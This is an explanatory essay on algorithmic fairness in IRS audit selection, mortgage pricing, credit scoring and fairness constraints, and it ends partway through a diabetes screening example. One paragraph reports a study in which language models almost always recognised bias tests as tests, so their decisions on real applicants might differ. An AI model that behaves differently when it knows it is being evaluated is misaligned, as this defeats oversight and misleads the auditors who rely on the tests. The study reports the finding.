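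The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports people with low or moderate earnings. It is refundable, so someone who owes $1,000 in tax and qualifies for a $4,000 credit receives $3,000. About 31 million households receive a total of $64 billion a year. In 2014 the maximum credit ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. A qualifying child must be related to the claimant, live with the claimant for more than half the year, and usually be under 19. Many claimants get these rules wrong, and most estimates put improper payments at about a quarter of the total.

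About 19% of taxpayers claimed the EITC in 2014, but their returns have accounted for 40% or more of individual audits in recent years. This emphasis dates from 1997, when the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in return for House Republicans' support for the credit's funding.

About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014 came from a programme called the Dependent Database. It combines fixed rules with risk scores based on the tax return and on government records of births, child custody and imprisonment. A computer selects the returns, and no examiner reviews the selection. The IRS says it considers neither race nor where a taxpayer lives.

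### What a mail audit does to a household

The IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by post. It sends the claimant a letter asking for documents, such as proof that a child lived in the home. In about two-thirds of cases the letter comes before the refund, which the agency then holds until the audit ends. The refund can be a large part of a poor family's income for the year. Black and colleagues quote the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official watchdog within the IRS, on families waiting for their refunds to pay for rent, car repairs or healthcare.

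If the claimant doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the credit. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of EITC mail audits ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, the taxpayer did not reply, or the reply was insufficient. Some of those people probably qualified but may not have understood the letter, or couldn't get the documents or find expert help. A model trained on the results of mail audits would therefore partly predict who struggles to answer a letter, which is a form of label bias. Failure to reply is also more common among Black taxpayers.

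### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equitably. Treasury economists responded by working with a Stanford team on anonymised tax records, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. The resulting paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), covers about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. It also uses nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked returns almost line by line. Because these returns were selected at random, they avoid the problem of selective labels.

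To estimate each taxpayer's race, the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods of typically 600 to 3,000 people. The method starts with the national odds that a person is Black and multiplies them by three ratios:

odds = national odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is the share of Black people who have that name or live in that neighbourhood, divided by the same share among other people. If 12.2% of the population is Black, the national odds that a person is Black are 0.122/0.878, or 0.139. If Black people are three times as likely as other people to have a person's first name, twice as likely to have the surname and four times as likely to live in the neighbourhood, the odds for that person become 0.139 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77%.

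Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. The researchers therefore repeated their main estimates using neighbourhood alone and got similar results.

The researchers still had to turn these probabilities into audit rates. They used two methods, one that should understate the gap and one that should overstate it. Suppose 20,000 taxpayers fall into two equal groups. Based on names and addresses, everyone in the first group has an estimated 20% chance of being Black and everyone in the second has an estimated 80% chance, and both estimates are accurate.

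| Audits | 20% group | 80% group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 240 of 8,000 (3%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |
| Other taxpayers | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) | 400 of 20,000 (2%) |

The true gap is 1.6 percentage points, but a researcher without data on race sees only the bottom row. The first method splits each audit according to the probability that the taxpayer is Black, so an audit in the 20% group counts as 0.2 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.8 of an audit of someone else. This gives audit rates of 2.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.52% for others, a gap of 0.96 points. The estimate is too low because the method assigns the same audit rate to Black and other taxpayers in the same group.

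The second method draws a straight line through the two groups' audit rates and extends it to imaginary groups that are 0% and 100% Black. It gives rates of 0.67% and 3.33%, a gap of 2.67 points. This gap is too large because the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to race, although people of both races had a higher audit rate in the second group.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black taxpayers must be audited at a higher rate, and among people of the same race, audit rates must rise with that probability. To check these conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. Data from six other states gave similar results.

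Among all taxpayers, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was an estimated 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for others. At the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

### Where the gap comes from

In the main calculation by Elzayn and colleagues, over 70% of the gap comes from differences among people who claim the EITC, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. About a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants of every race more often. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the share from differences among claimants anywhere from 32% to 83%, so these differences are clearly important, but their exact share depends on the method.

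Among people who did not claim the EITC, the gap in audit rates was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. Black and other taxpayers were audited in person at almost the same rate, so the disparity comes overwhelmingly from mail audits. It was largest among unmarried men with dependants who claimed the EITC. In that group, the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher than for other men.

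Elzayn and colleagues are confident that the IRS did not treat identical EITC returns differently because of race, since computers make most of the audit selections without information on race. They are less sure about higher-income taxpayers, because examiners may choose some of their returns by hand.

Differences in how much people underreport don't explain the gap either. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but among claimants who underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

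### The same returns with a different target

To test the effect of the target, Elzayn and colleagues simulated four rules for choosing 1.45% of EITC returns, the share that the IRS audited. They used random audits of EITC claimants as the population, so they knew what every audit would find. Two rules ranked returns by the total tax underreported from any source. The other two counted only money overclaimed through the EITC and two other refundable credits. For each target, one rule used a model's predictions and the other used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance.

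| Rule for choosing returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

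Both rules based on credits selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, while both rules based on total underreporting selected them less often. The rule that predicted total underreporting also found about 70% more missing tax per audit than the rule that predicted credit overclaims.

Two hypothetical taxpayers show why. A warehouse worker claims his partner's daughter, who lives with them. Because he and his partner are not married, the child doesn't qualify, and he has overclaimed $5,000 in credits. The rest of his return is correct. A self-employed builder earned $75,000 but reported $20,000, which makes her appear eligible for the EITC. She has overclaimed $2,500 in credits and owes another $12,000 in tax on the income she hid, a total of $14,500. A model that perfectly predicts credit overclaims would rank the worker first, while one that perfectly predicts total underreporting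 would rank the builder first.

Neither ranking uses race, but overclaimed credits and hidden business income are not equally common in both groups. In the random audits, examiners rejected at least one dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others', by the more cautious estimate. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black taxpayers contribute to this gap, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. The largest amounts of hidden business income were disproportionately on non-Black taxpayers' returns. Business income has no cap, whereas a credit overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit, so returns with large amounts of hidden business income dominate any ranking by total underreporting.

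The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, which leaves some doubt about how much of the actual gap the formula's target explains. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated model with that target produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.96. This is strong but indirect evidence that the target contributes to the disparity.

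The IRS has a reasonable case for its choice. Congress and the White House have long worried about improper payments of these credits, and federal law requires agencies to measure them. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other missing tax.

### What the model's inputs add

The target accounts for only part of the disparity. If the IRS had known who overclaimed credits and by how much, auditing the largest overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points. Using predictions raised the gap to 1.75 points. The extra two-thirds of a point comes from prediction errors that fall unequally on the two groups.

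The simulated model wrongly selected 2.2% of Black claimants who were not among the largest overclaimers, compared with 0.9% of non-Black claimants who were not. Among the largest overclaimers, it missed 72% of Black claimants and 82% of non-Black claimants. Both differences raise the audit rate for Black claimants. The IRS's own measure of whether a child is likely to be ineligible had errors in the same direction.

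Missing records may be one cause. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of those on other returns, while mothers' details were missing about equally often. An unmarried Black father who qualifies for the credit is therefore more likely to lack a record supporting his claim. This fits the especially large audit gap among unmarried men with dependants, but the researchers could not publish which inputs the IRS model relies on.

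Some of this inequality seems avoidable even if the IRS keeps its target. From the 20 most important inputs in their own model, the researchers removed six that differed markedly by race. The new model found about as much underreporting at the IRS's audit rate, with a substantially smaller gap. The IRS might need to remove different inputs from its real system, but the test suggests that it could reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

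### Predicting the chance or the amount

Whether a model predicts the chance of an error or its expected size also affects who gets audited. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $1,000, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. Ranking by chance puts the first taxpayer ahead, while ranking by expected amount puts the second ahead, because the expected amount is $8,000 for the second and $950 for the first.

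Black and colleagues tested this on random audits of taxpayers at all incomes, counting an error only if it exceeded $200. In these audits, errors became more common as income rose, and the top tenth of earners underreported the largest amounts. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers it ranked highest, or about 1.1 million a year. The first model in the table resembles the IRS's traditional method, and the random forests are more flexible.

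| Model | What it predicts | Tax found per year | Audits finding no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Chance of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | Amount underreported | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

The random forest predicted the chance of an error very accurately, but the audits it selected found half as much money as those selected by the simpler model. Most of the people selected had lower-middle or middle incomes, and none were in the top fifth. Errors on high earners' returns are harder to predict with confidence, so an accurate model of the chance of an error tends to select people who earn less, whose errors are smaller but more certain. Predicting the size of the error instead moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the tax found.

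It also meant that many more people would go through an audit that found nothing significant, about 260,000 a year at these rates, compared with about 40,000 under the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. Whether this increase is acceptable depends partly on who those people are, since a well-paid professional with an accountant can usually cope with an audit better than a family waiting for its refund.

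Black and colleagues also tried to make the distribution fairer by adding rules to the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. Requiring equal error rates across income groups cut the tax found to $0.5 billion, and the model still selected the highest earners too rarely. Changing what the model predicted improved fairness between income groups more and also raised revenue.

Whether an algorithm predicts the chance of an error or its amount does not explain the racial gap. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, predicting the chance instead of the amount widened the gap when the target was total underreporting and narrowed it when the target was overclaimed credits.

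### The cost of harder audits

Errors about dependants are cheap to investigate. An EITC audit costs the IRS an average of $23 in examiners' time, but $370 if the return has substantial business income. If the IRS targeted total underreporting, the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. On these averages, the cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

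Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, and per audit it clearly would. But the IRS would have to be able to pay for the extra work. For the cost of auditing the builder, it could audit 16 people like the warehouse worker and find $80,000 instead of $14,500. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has a financial reason to keep auditing the workers. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS might have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term if it changed its target. Even a partial change would help, because targeting total underreporting still produced a smaller racial gap than the IRS's actual selection when they held the share of audits going to business returns at its current level.

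The same problem arises across the whole income range. Black and colleagues found that audits of the top tenth of earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they assumed a fixed budget of $125 million and chose the returns that would bring in the most revenue per dollar spent, almost all the audits went to people with lower incomes. This is partly because the IRS has chosen to audit these people by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission of error.

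More recent evidence makes audits of high earners look like a better investment. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement records to estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Black and colleagues had counted only the examiner's time on each audit, so the newer estimate is probably the better guide. If it is right, the IRS can raise more money per dollar spent by auditing richer people, provided it has enough examiners with the necessary skills.

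### The IRS since 2023

In 2023 the IRS announced that it would study whether it could do more audits of business deductions by post. Doing so would make it cheaper to target total underreporting. The IRS also increased its focus on higher-income people in fiscal year 2024, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

By January 2026 the IRS had 17,517 audit and collection staff, almost 10,000 fewer than in the 2024 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In the 2025 fiscal year, new audits fell by 30% for individuals and by 27% for people with incomes above $400,000. The division for small businesses and the self-employed started no audits from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts*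 (2026). Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

Enforcement may have recovered somewhat since then. Treasury officials reported that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances rather than audits, so the increase doesn't show that audits have recovered.

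The loss of staff makes it harder to carry out the reform that Elzayn and colleagues favour, because finding hidden business income takes more time and expertise than questioning a claim for a child. The pressure to pursue credit overclaims has probably also grown. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The racial estimates by Elzayn and colleagues end with tax year 2018, so they can't show whether the gap has changed since the cuts.

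The IRS has found hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). In November 2026 an IRS official described a pilot of an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases (Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”*, 2026). The agent would begin work after existing machine-learning models had flagged unusual returns and the agency had compared them with other data. A person would still make the decision. A better investigator at this stage, human or automated, can clear people whom the earlier models flagged by mistake but can't find underreporting on the returns that those models passed over.

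## Who gains and who loses when lenders predict default more accurately?

More accurate predictions of default help lenders. They also help many borrowers, because safe applicants get cheaper loans once lenders can tell them apart from risky ones. But the risky ones then pay more, and in a large study of American mortgages, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit than white and Asian borrowers. A better model also does little for people whose credit records contain too little information to judge them by. Unlike the IRS, which can audit taxpayers at random to find out what its models miss, lenders rarely make loans at random, so they learn little about the people they refuse.

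### How a default risk becomes a price

A lender has to charge enough interest to cover the loans that go bad. Let p be the chance of default, L the size of the loan, R the interest rate, V the amount the lender recovers after a default, and f its own cost of borrowing. It breaks even when

(1 − p) × (1 + R) × L + p × V = (1 + f) × L.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this pricing rule to model a competitive mortgage market. Suppose a lender borrows at 3%, lends $100 and recovers $60 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even by charging 4.3% to someone with a 3% risk of default, 5.3% at a 5% risk and 6.7% at an 8% risk. Higher payments also make default more likely, so for some applicants no interest rate would cover the expected loss, and the lender refuses them.

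Suppose an old model gives 1,000 applicants the same 5% risk of default, and a better one gives 600 of them a 3% risk and 400 an 8% risk. The average is still 5%, but the 600 get cheaper loans and the 400 pay more. Fuster and colleagues prove that something like this always happens. A better model spreads predictions out around the same average, so some people look safer than before and others look riskier.

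The applicants who gain and those who lose may not be evenly divided between groups. If two groups have 500 applicants each, and 400 in the first are safer applicants but 200 in the second are, then 80% of the first group gain and 60% of the second lose. This happens even though neither model used group membership and the new estimates are right for everyone.

This can happen in two ways when a model doesn't use race. The first is that a newer model can be more flexible. If default risk is higher at both ends of the income range, an older model may miss this because it fits a straight line. A model that can fit the curve will raise its risk estimates for people at both extremes. A group with more varied incomes has more people there, so it can lose even if race has no connection with default.

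The other way is what Fuster and colleagues call triangulation, in which a model partly reconstructs race from other facts about borrowers. Suppose members of one racial group default more often than other people with the same income and credit score, perhaps because their jobs are less secure. A flexible model may find combinations of inputs that are common in that group and raise its estimate of default risk for anyone who has them.

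### Nine million mortgages

To measure these effects, Fuster and colleagues joined application records, which include race, to repayment records for 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They counted borrowers as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest. Both models used the same information on income, credit score, the loan and the property, but not race.

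The random forest was only slightly better at ranking borrowers, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.857, but it changed many individual estimates. The Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, the researchers' own summary, reports that machine learning lowered the estimated default risk of about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

The researchers then simulated a competitive market in which every lender used one model or the other. Interest rates in the table are in percentage points above or below the market average.

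| | Approved, logistic | Approved, forest | Average rate, logistic | Average rate, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

With more accurate default predictions, approvals rose in every group, and most among Black borrowers, but interest rates also rose for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The gap in average rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, an increase of about $90 a year on a $200,000 mortgage.

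Much of that increase seems to come from the newly approved borrowers. Among Black and Hispanic borrowers whom both models approved, the average rate rose by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Those whom only the forest approved paid a percentage point more than the market average, which pulled up the overall average. They may still have preferred an expensive mortgage to none. Rates also varied more among Black borrowers, with the standard deviation rising by about a quarter.

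A serious limitation of the simulation is that everyone in the data had got a mortgage. The "refused" borrowers in the table are people whom real lenders approved, so the study can't show how a better model would have treated the people whom lenders turned down.

### Did the model rediscover race?

The forest could predict from the other inputs whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, but barely better than the logistic model could (AUC of 0.753 against 0.749). To test how much this mattered, Fuster and colleagues added race to the logistic model's inputs. If the forest predicted default better mainly because it inferred race, this should have made the logistic model nearly as accurate.

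Adding race raised the logistic model's AUC from 0.8569 to 0.8573, while a random forest that also had race reached 0.8641. Race therefore accounted for about 6% of the total improvement, and the forest's greater flexibility for the rest. Measured by the share of predicted defaults that happened, race accounted for up to 31% of the improvement when the logistic model could also treat other inputs differently by race.

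This is good evidence that the forest's extra accuracy came mostly from flexibility. It is less direct evidence about the unequal prices, because a small part of the accuracy gain could have a larger effect on who pays more. But it does suggest that some groups would still gain less than others if a lender stopped the model from inferring race.

### Algorithms instead of loan officers

An algorithm could also help minority borrowers by replacing loan officers who discriminate. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared fintech lenders, which handle applications largely by algorithm, with other mortgage lenders. Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, over $450 million a year more in total. The gaps were similar at fintech and other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac,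 the government-sponsored mortgage companies, package into securities. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps on loans that the Federal Housing Administration insured in 2009–2015 and on refinancing loans it insured in 2018–2019.

In an earlier draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals, although they estimated that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applications from 2009 to 2015. Taking the loan officer out of the decision may therefore help people get a loan without giving them a fair price for it. One plausible reason is that lenders can set prices by how likely people are to shop around as well as by how likely they are to default. Comparing rates is an imperfect test, though, because some borrowers pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, and groups may differ in how often they do so.

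*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a single fintech lender, instead compared the lender's returns on loans to different groups. A lender that earns a higher return on loans to one group has charged that group more than its risk required. The audit found such racial and gender disparities even though the algorithm was formally neutral. These disparities could amount to unlawful disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although the federal rules changed in 2026. The audit covered only prices, so a lender that refused some minority applicants at random but priced its remaining loans fairly would pass.

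Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no demographic difference in any of 36 planned comparisons of language models' decisions, after correcting for multiple tests. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, which can suggest race. Their method detected disparities they had planted, so a large bias would probably have shown up. But the models nearly always identified the more obvious tests as tests, and their decisions about real applicants may differ. The models also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, by as much as any demographic effect in the study. This is a good reason not to ask a model to rank loan applicants side by side.

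*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) sets up 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair have the same credit score, income and loan, but one has a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Tests like this leave out a large part of the problem, because a model that treated every pair identically could still refuse creditworthy Black applicants more often if their credit scores were less reliable in practice.

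### Equally good borrowers with less informative files

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The lender approves anyone with an estimated default risk of 15% or less. It sees only each applicant's credit file, which looks either clean or worrying. People in the first group have long records, and the file gives the right impression 90% of the time. In the second group, many people have "thin" files, with few accounts or only a short history, and the file is right only 60% of the time.

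| | Long records | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file, would repay | 720 | 480 |
| Clean file, would default | 20 | 80 |
| Default risk with a clean file | 3% | 14% |
| Worrying file, would repay | 80 | 320 |
| Worrying file, would default | 180 | 120 |
| Default risk with a worrying file | 69% | 27% |

The lender approves everyone with a clean file and refuses everyone else. It turns away 10% of the good borrowers in the first group and 40% in the second, even though the groups are equally creditworthy, the lender applies the same threshold to both, and the estimated risks are calibrated for both.

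Poor information doesn't always hurt good borrowers. If the lender accepted default risks of up to 30%, it would approve everyone with a thin file, including all 800 good borrowers, while still refusing 80 good borrowers with long records. Thin files do the most harm when a lender is selective, because it then refuses applicants who look average.

### How noisy are real credit scores?

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how accurately VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicts default among American mortgage applicants. They used credit records on 50 million people and inferred race from names and addresses. The score's AUC, a measure of how well it separates people who default from those who don't, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

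They then tried to close the gap by training separate models for each group, and also models that gave both groups equal weight, using 219 facts from credit reports. Neither approach made a meaningful difference. The same facts predicted default in much the same way for everyone, so separate models added little.

The content of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences like these accounted for roughly half the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some lenders may not report missed payments, or that these borrowers' incomes may be more volatile,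 which would make a first default harder to predict with any data.

To estimate the effect of less precise scores, they modelled lenders who combine a credit score with other information about each applicant. At the time, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making the scores equally precise across groups would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap, and nearly half of that gain would come from people lenders were wrongly refusing. For low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also reveal more people who should not have got a loan.

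These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a perfectly competitive market and errors that follow a bell curve. The finding that scores are less accurate for minority applicants is more reliable because it comes directly from the records.

### The same score for different risks

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, so they didn't have to guess anyone's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 on the newer VantageScore 4.0, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. The score therefore understated the difference in risk between the two groups.

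In 2022, the company behind the score used postcodes as a stand-in for race and argued that the score showed no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it came mainly from the use of postcodes.

Noise in credit scores can make them too generous to Black borrowers on average and still cause lenders to refuse too many creditworthy Black applicants. The average score was 621 for Black people and 719 for white people. Because 650 lies between those averages, an error is more likely to have raised the score of a Black person with a 650 and lowered that of a white person with the same score. Blattner and Nelson's simulations confirm that noise alone can make the same score correspond to different risks. Noise also makes a creditworthy Black person more likely to have a score that is too low. Bakker and colleagues also found a racial gap in scores among people who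 later had the same repayment record, much as COMPAS had unequal error rates among defendants who behaved the same way.

Noise explains only part of the difference in average scores, because the groups also differed in how often they missed payments. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a recent delinquency of at least 90 days, compared with 36% of white people. Income and wealth explained at most about a third of such gaps. More accurate scores would help people whose records misrepresent them, but much of the difference in average scores would remain.

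### Why a constraint cannot supply the missing information

A regulator could require the lender in the invented example to approve both groups equally often. The lender now approves 740 people with long records and 560 with thin files, so it would need to approve 180 more people with thin files. All of them would have worrying files, and the lender could not tell which ones would repay. If it chose them at random, about 131 would repay and 49 would default.

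| Thin-file group | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 480 | 80 |
| Equal approval rates | 611 | 129 |
| Files as informative as the other group's | 720 | 20 |

The constraint helps 131 good borrowers, and a society might decide that this is worth 49 extra defaults. Better files would help 240 good borrowers and prevent 60 defaults. The lender could also equalise approvals by turning away 180 people with long records, about 175 of whom would have repaid, without approving any more people in the second group.

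Letting the model use race wouldn't help in this example, because a lender who knows that someone belongs to the second group still can't tell whether that person's file is misleading. Searching for a less discriminatory model has the same limit when every model considered uses the same thin files.

### What other data could add

Lenders already use information beyond credit scores, such as the applicant's other debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. When Blattner and Nelson removed this information from their model, wrongful refusals rose more for minority and low-income applicants than for others. This suggests that additional information can help most when an applicant's credit file is weakest.

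This is also the argument for "alternative data", such as rent payments or the money moving in and out of a bank account. Someone who has never had a credit card may have paid rent on time for ten years. A lender could also see from their bank records that they regularly have money left at the end of the month.

But more data won't necessarily narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which traditional credit reports often leave out, the gap did not shrink. They point to earlier research in which payday borrowers were often behind on ordinary debts too, so the new records may have repeated what the old ones contained.

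Phone and utility bills might give lenders more information, but using them would hurt some applicants. Bakker and colleagues found that unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills were the most common source of early delinquencies. Such bills usually enter a credit file only after they have gone unpaid. Recording the ones people pay would help reliable customers with thin files stand out, while fuller records of late payment would lower other people's scores. Any new source of data will help some applicants and hurt others, just as the random forest did. Its value for thin-file applicants depends on whether it separates those who would repay from those who wouldn't, which an independent study can test by comparing the new score with later repayment in each group.

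### Loans that nobody makes

Selective labels can make a lender's mistaken refusals permanent. If the lender believes that people with a certain kind of thin file have a 20% risk of default when the true figure is 10%, and it refuses them all, it can never discover the error from its own records.

An applicant who is refused a loan can't build a record of repaying it, so their credit file stays thin and their next score is just as noisy. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", meaning that past unequal access to credit can keep producing unequal access even after the original cause has gone.

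Refused applicants have no mortgage repayment records, so one study used their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, as a substitute. More than 90% of applicants had at least one such account. Among approved applicants, serious default on these debts helped predict mortgage default. The substitute is least useful for people with no other credit, whom lenders also know least about.

Bank examiners periodically check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks tend to approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the applicants it would normally have narrowly refused have a default rate of about 30%. Using this method on real refinancing loans, Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers at the margin and 6.3% for others. These similar rates give no sign that banks held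 minority applicants to a higher standard, but the method doesn't measure default risk among applicants far below the threshold.

A lender could randomly approve some applicants it would normally reject, to learn whether they repay. Blattner told Stanford's business school that some fintech companies already do something similar, "giving loans and then learning". Suppose a lender approves 500 randomly chosen applicants rated at 20% risk by its model. If only 50 of them, or 10%, default, the model has overestimated the risk of lending to such people, and the lender can start approving more of them. It can also collect bank-account data from all 500 and check whether the data would have identified the 50 who defaulted in advance.

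Random approval harms some borrowers as well as lenders, since someone who defaults on an experimental loan ends up with a worse credit record. Small loans would limit the damage, but a borrower who repays one may still struggle with a mortgage. Borrowers who repay gain a record that other lenders can see, which no adjustment to the model could have given them.

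## What happens when a fairness rule is imposed on the algorithm?

The lender with thin files could approve both groups equally often only by lending to more people who would default, because the rule gives it no new information about applicants. Fairness constraints come in three main forms. Blinding withholds race, sex or another protected trait from the model. Equal decision rates require the model to flag the same share of each group, and equal error rates require it to make a given mistake equally often in each group. All three can hurt the people they are meant to protect, as an example from diabetes screening shows, but the loss varies widely and is close to zero in some public programmes.

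### Blinding a diabetes test

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained two models of diabetes risk on a US health survey of about 18,000 adults. One used age and body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, and the other also used race and ethnicity. The threshold for recommending a test was a risk of 1.5%.

The blind model underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a risk of 1.15% for a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, too low for a test, although about 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 and recommended a test, although only 1.3% of such patients have the disease. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients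 would have a test whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

Other facts about a patient don't easily replace race. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) gave a race-blind model much more information from the same survey, including family history, waist size, income and health insurance, but its estimates were still wrong in the same way.

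Including race doesn't fix a model trained to predict the wrong outcome, though. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict doctors' diagnoses alone, instead of the survey's blood tests and diagnoses combined, it underestimated everyone's risk. The error was worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model used race.

Blinding a model to sex causes a similar problem in criminal justice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that sex-blind tools tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending and underestimate men's. COMPAS had the same problem in Broward County, where fewer than half of the women with high scores reoffended. A court that meant to detain only people with a risk above 50%, and assumed that anyone with a high score met that threshold, would detain these women by mistake. Where the law allows it, estimating risk separately for women and men would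 correct the error.

### Many wrong decisions, little lost health

The 14% and 9% figures count all decisions equally, but some wrong decisions matter much more than others, so Coots and colleagues put a value on each one. They set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70, which implies a threshold of about 1.4%. If a test costs $100 in money and time, an Asian patient with a 2% risk gains 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4, or $40, on average from having one. The white patient with a 1.3% risk loses about $9 on average. Both patients are close to the threshold, where the expected benefit of a test equals its cost.

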